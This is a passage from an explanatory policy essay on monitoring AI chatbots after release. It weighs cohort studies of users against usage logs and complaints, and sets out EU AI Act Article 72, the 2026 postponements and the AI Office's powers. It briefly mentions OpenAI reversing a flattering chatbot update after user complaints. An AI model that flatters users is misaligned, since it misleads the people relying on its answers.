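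Dai and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for systems that collect voluntary reports. A developer that runs its own reporting system has the most information and can fix problems directly, but it may ignore what it finds. An outside organisation can put pressure on the developer, but knows much less about the product. Participants can partly make up for this by giving data to researchers themselves. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect volunteers' data about YouTube's recommendations, and found that non-English speakers were the most seriously affected by videos they regretted seeing.

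If developers refuse to cooperate, the centre cannot find new users at sign-up. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information voluntarily with public bodies. They wanted regulators to make companies give approved researchers access.

### Does the law require anyone to ask users?

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, or from other sources. A provider could rely on technical logs and complaints, so the article does not oblige it to question users.

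The article applies only to high-risk systems, which include some that identify people from their faces and some used in the courts. Having millions of users does not by itself make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

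The start date of Article 72 itself is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 72* page places it in Chapter IX, whereas the postponement covers parts of Chapter III. On a literal reading, the article has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for AI in some regulated products.

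But the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed, and so have the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check. Most systems already on the market when those rules take effect will also be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

The 2026 regulation also dropped a plan for the Commission to impose a standard template by law. The Commission must instead publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the guidance to recommend that providers follow a sample of users, but not to require it.

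Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties concerning "systemic" risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. The European Commission describes following an approved code of practice as a simple way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* commits developers who sign it to appropriate monitoring after release. Its examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, analysis of usage data and support for independent research. Developers must consider these methods but can choose others. A cohort study would fit the code well, although many of the harms it might find, such as a tax fine for one plumber, are not systemic risks.

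The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing, both of which depend on someone reporting a problem. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that even the duty to report serious incidents may not cover some future incidents.

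The AI Office could still help bring about a cohort study. Under the 2026 regulation, it alone supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many chatbots. If it investigates such a developer, it can make the developer's promises binding, and the developer could perhaps offer to pay for an independent study of its users.

### Why not rely on usage logs and voluntary reports?

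A developer could reasonably object that it already has more data than any cohort could provide. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms one in 10,000, or 10,000 people. If only 1% of them complain, the developer gets 100 reports, whereas a cohort with answers from 10,000 users would probably include about one case. The developer's logs also cover every user with an account, including those who would never join a study, and don't depend on users' memories.

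Logs and reports are also faster. Users' complaints led OpenAI to reverse its flattering update in about a week, before researchers following a cohort would have sent their first follow-up questionnaire. Both can also reveal problems that nobody predicted. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to group conversations with its chatbot Claude and find unexpected kinds of use. They also found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and that researchers could have noticed the increase almost as it happened.

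These are good reasons to use logs and reports as the first warning, especially for sudden or very rare harms. But the log of the plumber's conversation ends with a confident answer about tax and perhaps his thanks. The fine arrives five months later, so the log does not record it, and he does not file a complaint because he does not suspect the chatbot. A thousand users with the same problem could go unnoticed in the same way. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit posts cannot show how common such use is or what caused the increase.

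A cohort can also show how many cases the cheaper methods miss. Suppose 40 participants lose money after following the chatbot's advice, and the panel confirms this from their conversations. The centre could then check how many of the 40 had complained and how many the developer's own log search had flagged. If the search had flagged four, it would probably be detecting about a tenth of such cases, and the developer could adjust its estimates for users who never joined the study.
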